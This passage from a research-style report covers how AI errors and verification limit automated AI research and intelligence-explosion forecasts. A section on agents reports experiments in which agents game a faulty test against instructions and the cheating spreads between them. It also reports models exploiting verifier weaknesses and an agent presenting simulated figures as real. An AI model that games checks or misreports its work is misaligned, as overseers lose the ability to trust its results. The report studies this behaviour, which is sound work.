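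This can make partial automation either better or worse than it looks. In Gans and Goldfarb's model in *O-Ring Automation*, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker can do the rest more carefully. People who no longer write code could, for instance, spend longer interpreting results. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of consecutive steps that AI carries out by itself, and finds that productivity does not rise linearly with AI quality. A likely reason is that small gains in accuracy per step let an AI system complete much longer chains.

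The O-ring model fits research only where nobody catches errors between steps. If a check finds four out of five faults and the laboratory repairs them, the chance of success in the six-stage example rises from 90% to 98% for each stage, and from 53% to 89% for the whole project. Small experiments usually allow such repairs.

Large training runs can tolerate fewer errors because they combine many earlier decisions. Suppose a run includes 20 accepted changes, each with a 2% chance of a hidden fault that ruins the result. The run will succeed 67% of the time. Chan and colleagues say the longest runs last three months or more. If the laboratory discovers a failure only at the end of a three-month run and has to start again, it will need 4.5 months on average to get a good model. If it discovers each failure after one month, the average falls to 3.5 months. Early detection can therefore prevent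 most of the delay even if errors are just as common. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to help by finding bugs before a run and monitoring it overnight.

### Reliability in models of an intelligence explosion

Forecasters mostly treat reliability as a requirement for starting an intelligence explosion, rather than a limit on its speed afterwards. AI 2027's takeoff forecast begins with a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading laboratory, but faster and more cheaply. Such a system is reliable enough by definition. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* separately covers the task length and success rate it would need. Slow progress on reliability would therefore delay the start of this explosion without changing its later course. The same group's revised model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation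 of coding about three to five years later, largely because it projects a smaller AI speedup of research before that point.

The takeoff forecast accounts for errors in two places. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that writing code about 100 times as fast would speed up research as a whole only about fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. (Amdahl's law gives this result if about 19% of the work does not speed up.) Errors enter first within that estimate, where better bug-testing and monitoring save enough computing to multiply the pace by 1.2 to 2. They enter again as blind spots that the AI coders share because they are all copies of one another. These blind spots multiply the pace by 0.8 to 1 for coders, and by as little as 0.3 or so once AI systems do all the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland call some of these numbers wild guesses, but at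 the low end, correlated errors could remove more than half of the expected speed-up.

Models that begin with full automation leave out human checking altogether. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. After full automation they assume that E grows in proportion to A, so progress accelerates if r, which is λ/β, is above 1. They take their figures from a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill that Epoch AI published. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three ranges of uncertainty extend well below 1. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if nothing else held it back.

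If errors are added to this model and waste half of the automated researchers' work at every stage, progress is 2.6 (2^1.4) times slower, and the tenfold rise takes about 45 months. It still happens, because r hasn't changed. To prevent it, errors would have to waste a growing share of the work as the software improves. With the same values, every tenfold improvement in software has to provide at least 5.3 times as much useful research labour, or the acceleration fades. That could happen if more advanced research is also much harder to check. If reliability improves along with capability, the wasted share shrinks instead.

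Forethought, a research organisation, makes a similar case about computing and data. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of computing would not slow an explosion until its late stages. In reply to worries about data, Forethought argues that AI will have access to some real-world tasks on which it can check its work and try again. Both arguments are strongest for the research stages in the upper rows of the table.

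Progress could also speed up where results are easy to check and then stall. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with running existing models efficiently, which is easy to measure, than with designing new architectures. If two necessary processes each use half the computing and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. The team calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". AI might also become far better at easily verified work, including much of mathematics and coding, without improving as fast at anything else.

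The time needed for training and checking sets another limit. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero. A laboratory that needs 4.5 months for a successful run could produce fewer than three generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, and laboratories can also improve a model between large runs.

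Sceptics can answer that all these forecasts understate the problem of imperfect verifiers, because errors can pass from one model to the next. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models on answers that a verifier has accepted. If some of those answers are wrong, the next model learns from the errors and may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. More computing power would not fix this, but better verifiers or stronger starting models could.

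How much weight this deserves depends on evidence from outside the models. A note published by METR (2026), written by two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computing and skills that apply to only some kinds of algorithm. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

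## What laboratories and researchers report about errors and speed

Unreliable AI systems have been especially useful in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean catches mistakes with little effort. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions on which theorists had built much of their work. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and theorists had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model found one that takes about n^1.9992 steps, in a session of 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. The two computer scientists, who had tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and strengthened the algorithm. After they wrote the paper, Claude checked its main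 results in Lean.

For a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring the algorithm's overheads. The result is evidence of peak capability, but it will not make software noticeably faster.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), a result about when random logic puzzles stop having solutions, states this limit for its own Lean proof. Language models did most of the research, and the author does not claim that a person checked every step. The risk that a formal statement is wrong is greater in fields that have no established library of definitions. For *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found the core proof and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the Lean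 version, including the basic definitions. The author inspected these definitions but warns that they could still contain errors. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026), a follow-up to the 3SUM result, lists numerical values that are "computed, not proved".

People can share the remaining work with AI reviewers. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models found the proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The author chose the questions, read the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions.

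These papers can't provide an error rate, because mathematicians publish the proofs that worked and seldom count the attempts that failed. They show that AI can prove new theorems even if it often fails, provided checking is automatic. People then spend their time choosing questions, checking definitions and making sense of the results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the need to make sense of results when discussing an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing. In this kind of research, human understanding now seems to limit progress more than AI errors do.

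### Automated experiments

Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent of Lean, but a program can score some of them within minutes. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave an AI agent the code for training a small language model and let it work alone for two days. VentureBeat describes what happens in each round:

1. The agent thinks of an improvement and changes the code.
2. It trains the small model for a fixed time, typically five minutes.
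3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data.
4. It keeps the change if the score improved and undoes it if not.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. About 97% of its attempts failed, but each failure took only a few minutes of computing. When Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model, they cut its training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. At least some of the changes were therefore real improvements, though a few could have passed by luck because the agent made so many attempts.

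The agent's errors and the available computing power together limited the speed of this loop. A more accurate agent would have wasted fewer experiments, and more processors would have made up for lower accuracy.

Others have used similar methods on their own software. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, head of the online-shopping company Shopify, applied a variant of the loop to Liquid, the company's template software. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run at Google.

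| Project | Automatic check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's small language model | Prediction of unseen text | 20 of about 700 changes kept, 11% less training time for a larger model |
| An internal Shopify model | Quality and speed | 37 experiments overnight, 19% better performance |
| Shopify's Liquid | Test suite and speed benchmark | 93 saved changes, 53% faster |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Nearly 17,000 unit tests | 2 changes accepted and 4 rejected by reviewers, about 40% less preparation time in long sessions |

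All four reports describe runs that worked, and Google published its account to promote a new model. Google's reviewers rejected four of the six changes, even though the project had thousands of tests. The rejected changes were not necessarily faulty, because programmers also turn down working code that would be hard to maintain. But the reviewers evidently could not rely on the tests alone to decide what to keep.

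Karpathy's agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself, and the whole program had only 630 lines. Some critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. He replied that his agent is far more powerful because it can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. He expects every leading laboratory to run such loops at scale and calls the remaining obstacles "just engineering". He says the goal must be "reasonably efficient to evaluate". This condition excludes some of the most important decisions in AI research.

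### What the laboratories say about their own speed

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI has automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the previously steady upward trend in Google's internal index of AI capability. Google attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

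Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next models.

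Both accounts could be true. AI help can be a major factor in progress without changing the overall trend if further progress is also getting harder, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The later Gemini 4 models may also have benefited more from AI help than Argon did. Incentives may play a part, because a finding of no acceleration makes a new model look safer, while a chief executive has reason to emphasise momentum. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, though such a trend would be slow to show an acceleration that had just begun.

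The 88% figure is a poor measure of speed because it counts code changes rather than working hours, and steering a change could take one sentence or a whole day. By Amdahl's law, the time people spend limits the speed-up. The figure also does not show whether people stepped in because the AI made mistakes or because they wanted to decide what it should build.

OpenAI has a clearer example of a measured gain. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a roundup of AI news, reports that the company's Codex team had GPT-5.5 analyse weeks of user traffic and devise better ways to share work among servers. This made the servers produce text more than 20% faster. The result was easy to measure, as in Karpathy's loop, but it doesn't show that research became faster.

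In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed restraints on AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposal makes most sense if he expects new models to contribute to their successors almost immediately. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These proposals are evidence of what the companies expect, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up research today.

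Experts also disagree about what to infer from heavy AI use inside laboratories. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers see this use as a sign that fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see it as a routine extension of existing software tools. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation. They propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

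### Trials with programmers and the cost of review

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has the best score, 49.1%, so even the best model in that comparison produces an unacceptable change about half the time. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task with a 12-minute check, a 49% success rate would save about 17 minutes on average. The saving would be larger if the programmer could repair rejected changes instead of starting again.

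The benchmark measures acceptability but not time. Boonstra (2026) writes in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that one Google team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. This is only one team's experience, but it fits Amdahl's law.

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how AI affected working time. In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks with AI took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR lists the AI's low reliability among the likely causes of the slowdown, along with the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects,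 which left less for AI to add.

Those models are now old, and METR's 2026 follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, suggests that AI now saves programmers time. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part when they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Random assignment avoids the errors people make when they judge their own speed, but becomes harder to carry out as AI gets more useful.

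### Scientists' untested hypotheses

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would let them do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

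The survey records what scientists believe about their time, and those beliefs may be wrong. The programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The answers about backlogs may be more dependable, because scientists can compare a list of ideas with the experiments they have run. These answers suggest that scientists were limited more by their capacity to test ideas than by their supply of ideas. The survey does not show how many of the untested hypotheses were good, so errors could still account for part of the backlog.

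### Cheating that spreads between agents

When many agents work together, one agent's bad work can influence the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could honestly submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

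When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw these cheats still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Using more agents may not make up for their unreliability, because agents that read one another's work can come to share the same errors, which voting can't remove. A laboratory could reduce the problem by not letting agents see one another's work until they have submitted their answers, but it would lose some of the benefit of collaboration.

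The results also suggest ways to reduce cheating. Cheating fell sharply when an honest agent posted a warning, although most agents still cheated if the system had already accepted a cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% versus 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models compare may depend on the setting.

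Because Vaid used random assignment, the experiments show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. They do not show how often this happens in a laboratory, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task had a faulty test. They also did not measure whether cheating slows research.

Agents can pass on false results even when no test is faulty. 404 Media reports that a Google employee asked Jetski, an internal coding agent, where the figures in one of its reports had come from. Jetski replied that a second agent had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems. The false figures came to light only because the employee asked. This is a single anecdote, which employees shared as a joke.

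### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The 2026 results show a wide gap, with AI systems proving theorems that had defeated specialists while the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 is 49.1%. Training helps explain this, because developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes the gains from reasoning models as particularly large where answers are easy to verify.

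It is harder to establish that the gap is growing, because that would take comparable measurements of both kinds of work over time, and FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to show a trend. The closest evidence is Naam's analysis of company data, which found that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew more slowly than METR's trend would predict. But open-ended abilities are improving too. Clark describes SciResearch-Eval, a test of scientific judgement in which agents run experiments and the equipment fails unexpectedly. Only a couple of the most powerful models coped. Clark reads this as a sign that the strongest models are getting better at handling surprises, which suggests that reliability improves somewhat with capability.

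Researchers can also turn open-ended questions into verifiable ones. Karpathy's loop, for example, replaces the question of how best to train a language model with a score that takes five minutes to measure. However, a better score on a small model may not carry over to large ones, and nobody has a comparable score for choosing what to study.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The review bottleneck at Google and the scientists' untested hypotheses fit that view. Errors could also explain both, because people review code and test hypotheses partly to find out which are wrong.
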